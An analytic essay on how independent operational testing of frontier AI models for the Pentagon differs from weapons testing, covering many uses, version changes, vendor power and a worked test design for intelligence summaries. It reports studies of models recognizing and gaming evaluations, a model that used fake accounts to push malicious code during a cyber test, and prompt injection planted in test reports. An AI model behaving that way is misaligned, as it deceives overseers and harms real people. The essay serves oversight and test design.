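Frontier models differ from weapons in ways that complicate almost every step of an operational test. Most of these differences make independent testing harder but no less useful. A few weaken the case for it, mainly because the Pentagon can stop using a model far more easily than it can return a fleet of aircraft.

### One model, many missions

Operational testers judge a weapon against a mission. The Army can say what its backpack radio is for, so testers can send soldiers out in the rain and count the messages that arrive. Nobody can describe a general model's purpose as precisely. The Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps have all made GenAI.mil their preferred platform for generative AI, according to JTNC, a Pentagon office for military communications. One officer may use it to edit a memo while another asks it to compare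 supply routes.

No test could cover every such use. Comprehensive testing has become challenging for many systems that use AI, according to USD(R&E)'s *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the Pentagon's developmental testing office.

A model's good result on one task is also weak evidence of how it will do on another. Kane and Chaudhry write that the reliability of frontier models varies enormously by task. They cite a benchmark on which models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions and, when asked about things that don't exist, invented answers up to 94 percent of the time. The benchmark dates from 2025, so it doesn't show much about today's models. The first range also seems to compare different models on the same kind of question, so it doesn't show much about how one model varies between tasks.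 Still, a unit that needs a model to read garbled intercepts would be unwise to rely on the model's score for writing code.

Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by approving a model for a specific use instead of for all uses. Weapons testers already do something similar, as when the Director insisted on testing the C-17's airdrops specifically. An evaluator could find a model suitable for summarizing reports without judging whether it is suitable for choosing targets.

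The program office would then have to limit people to the approved uses, which is difficult with a tool that will attempt almost any request. Logs of requests would at least let officials notice when people started using a memo-writing tool for targeting.

### A product that changes after the test

Test results stay useful only while the product stays roughly the same, which is why the Director's office will exclude the T-7A prototypes' flights from its final evaluation. A model's answers depend on its weights, its standing instructions, the tools it can use, the documents it can search and the filters that screen its output. Someone can change any of these overnight without the users noticing.

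Weapons change too, so the difference is one of degree. The M16 rifle became much less reliable when the Army changed its gunpowder. The Director's office listed testing weapons "built to change over time" among its goals, in slides put online by SERC (2024), a Pentagon-sponsored research center.

The Department of Defense manual on testing AI excludes generative models, but some of its rules would suit them well. Program managers must decide which events will trigger new operational tests once a system is in use. Test plans must track changes between versions of the model and its data, and testers must support returning to an earlier version if a new one causes trouble.

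If evaluators freeze a version of the model for the trial, the contract would have to require the developer to keep it available afterward, because the developer may want to retire it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says testing before deployment is necessary but argues that control should depend more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorization. An approval that expires unless officials renew it would suit an AI model better than the single production decision that the weapons laws center on.

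### Models that recognize a test

A radio works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, though the soldiers using it may try harder when observers are watching. A frontier model can often recognize, or suspect, that it is being tested, which researchers call **evaluation awareness**.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That figure does not measure how often the model was confident of this or behaved differently as a result.

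*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers asked each model questions about the origin of 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76 percent of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. The newest model from each of the three big developers did better than its predecessors. Because the researchers asked directly, the results show how well models can recognize a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted.

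The effect on behavior is much less clear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts without the sentence and 7 percent with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 percent to 53 percent. The work took a few days and covered one task, and the author calls it very tentative.

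Two OpenAI researchers, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), found a gap in the opposite direction. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, looked at how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect explanations of what the test was for moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions.

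Given these results, someone testing a frontier model may not know whether it will do better or worse in real use than in testing, so they have no reliable way to correct for the difference. Army planners, by contrast, can assume that a system's reliability will drop by about 10 percent in its operational test.

In 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. But as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company offered little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed.

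One outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The Director could similarly report that a weapon's test was inadequate.

Bad behavior in a test still counts. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack on real people unconnected to the task. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

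Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

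Good behavior is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from better training or from awareness of the test.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by testing with real documents and the instructions and tools used in daily work, then comparing the results with a sample of the model's behavior in service. Li and colleagues also want testers to report, along with the results, how recognizable the test is.

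A third method is to adjust the model's internal activity. Researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then used this method to make it behave in tests as it did with real users. Outsiders usually can't do this with commercial frontier models because they lack access to the models' internals.

### One customer among many

The Pentagon is often a weapon's main or only buyer and pays for its development, so it can write testers' access into the contract before the company builds anything. A frontier developer has usually finished its model before the Pentagon subscribes. It can also refuse terms it finds too intrusive, because it doesn't depend on the Pentagon's business.

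Being the main buyer does not guarantee access, as the Air Force's long negotiations over contractors' data show.

The Pentagon also bargains hard over AI when it cares about a contract term, as it did over "any lawful use". It could make access for testers a condition of working on its most classified networks. Each of the eight companies cleared for that work would find the condition harder to refuse than a sole supplier would.

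Frontier AI developers might all refuse to hand over their training data. They are more likely to agree to smaller requests, such as providing a frozen version of the model, giving notice of changes, allowing access before release and promising not to record the testers' questions.

### Who controls the test?

The Army takes delivery of its radios before the operational test, but an AI model may never leave the developer's computers. The developer can then see the testers' questions, as with the mission-planning program. Its engineers may also be the only people who can switch off a safeguard or explain a strange answer.

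Even a government body with a strong technical staff may rely on the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. AISI tested early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in collaboration with Anthropic. If a company withdrew from such an arrangement, the testers would have to wait for the public version.

Evaluation awareness makes deeper access more valuable. Apollo Research (2026) warns that this awareness gets harder to detect as models improve, because more capable models are likely to conceal it better.

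If the Pentagon can't get a copy of the model to run on its own computers, the developer's engineers could operate it while government officials watch. The Department of Defense manual also provides for a "trusted agent" who helps the testers build and maintain their test data. This person could keep the test questions from the developer.

### Thirty days

Testing a weapon can take years, but ordinary troops spend little of that time using it under realistic conditions. The Army took from April to June to run trials of the Sergeant York in simulated combat, and the valid ones added up to about 26 hours. Much of the work in such a test goes into moving, measuring and repairing equipment.

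Unlike a weapon, an AI model doesn't have to be taken to a test range, and testers can run hundreds of trials at once. They need time to find suitable documents, agree on the right answers and recruit users, but they could do this before a new model arrives and reuse the material for the next one. The Department of Defense manual tells testers to automate as much as they can and to keep pace with the model's development.

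Rare mistakes limit what testers can establish. To be 95 percent confident that a model makes a serious error in fewer than 1 percent of its summaries, testers need about 300 summaries with no serious errors, because a model with a 1 percent error rate would have only about a 5 percent chance of such a run (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). For an error rate of one in 1,000, they need about 3,000. A computer could produce that many summaries in a day, but people would have to decide which errors were serious.

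The 30-day goal is also a policy choice, not a property of AI. The Secretary could keep it for AI that writes memos and allow more time for AI that chooses targets.

### A test for a model that summarizes intelligence

Suppose an Army brigade wants a model to summarize patrol reports and intercepted messages. The Army's operational test agency collects 400 recent classified reports that the developer has never seen, including the brigade's usual share of garbled intercepts. Twelve ordinary analysts, some on the night shift, read them during a three-day exercise. Each report goes to two analysts, one with the model and one without it.

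An opposing team alters 80 of the reports. It plants false details in some and hides instructions in others, such as an order not to mention a certain bridge. Hiding instructions this way is called **prompt injection**, and it has the same role in this test as the jammer had in the test of the imaginary radio.

The agency sets its criteria before the exercise. An analyst fails on a report if the final summary omits or misstates a fact that a commander would act on. Experienced analysts from outside the brigade write the answer key. To pass, the analysts using the model must do at least as well as those without it, both on the ordinary reports and on the altered ones.

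| Reports | Failures with the model | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| 320 ordinary reports | 16 (5%) | 24 (7.5%) |
| 80 altered reports | 28 (35%) | 8 (10%) |

The analysts take four minutes a report with the model and 11 without it. All 800 readings take 100 hours, or a little over eight hours for each analyst.

On ordinary reports, the difference in failures could easily be due to chance, but the model saves a lot of time. On altered reports, the analysts do much worse with the model, by far more than chance would explain. An evaluator would have good reason to call the model ineffective against an enemy who knows the brigade uses it. The brigade might still use it for reports from its own patrols, which would be harder for an enemy to alter.

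The typical users, realistic data, adversary and fixed criteria all come from weapons testing with little change. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that technical measures may not match performance in operations and wants testers to keep revising their metrics, which would complicate the use of fixed criteria. The agency can revise the metrics between tests, as long as it does not change the criteria after seeing the results they apply to.

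The agency can't search the developer's training data for copies of its reports, but recent classified documents are unlikely to be in it. That protection ends if the developer sees the reports during a test, so the agency should run the model on government computers and replace some of the reports for each new test.

The agency also has to allow for evaluation awareness. It can give the model the reports in their usual format and at their usual pace, without mentioning a test. During the first month of real use, it can check a sample of summaries against the original reports. A failure rate far from 5 percent on ordinary reports would be a reason to doubt the test, although the analysts' habits or the reports might also have changed.

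Finally, one verdict cannot cover every later version. The agency might agree in advance on a retest for each kind of change:

| Change | Possible retest |
|---|---|
| New wording in the model's instructions | Run the 400 reports through the model overnight and check the summaries against the answer key |
| A new tool or source of documents | The same, plus new attempts to deceive the model |
| A new version of the model | The same, plus a one-day trial with analysts |

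A new version needs the extra trial because the overnight check would not show whether the analysts had started to trust the model too much.

### Which differences weaken the case?

The strict rules for weapons exist partly because full production is hard to undo, while an office that dislikes a model can cancel its subscription or return to the previous version. This weakens the case for an independent test before every purchase, but not before a use with irreversible effects. Units can also come to depend on a model, which makes it harder to give up, especially if their analysts get out of practice at reading the reports themselves.

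The leading models have many customers besides the Pentagon. Companies, researchers and government institutes all test these models, so the Pentagon has less need to repeat general tests of their abilities. It still has to test how its own analysts cope with altered intercepts, since nobody else is likely to.

Evaluation awareness could put outside testers at a particular disadvantage. If only the developer can examine a model's internal activity, the developer's assessment may predict the model's behavior better than an outsider's test through an ordinary account. But the developer would still choose what to measure and what to publish, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.2. An independent evaluator with the same access could check both choices.

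Frequent updates, weak bargaining power, the developer's control of the model and the shortage of time make a developer's judgment of its own product harder to check, but no more impartial. At some point an office may be unable to arrange a proper test. If the brigade could not get a frozen version of its model in time, it could use the model to sort old reports while its analysts kept reading the new ones themselves.
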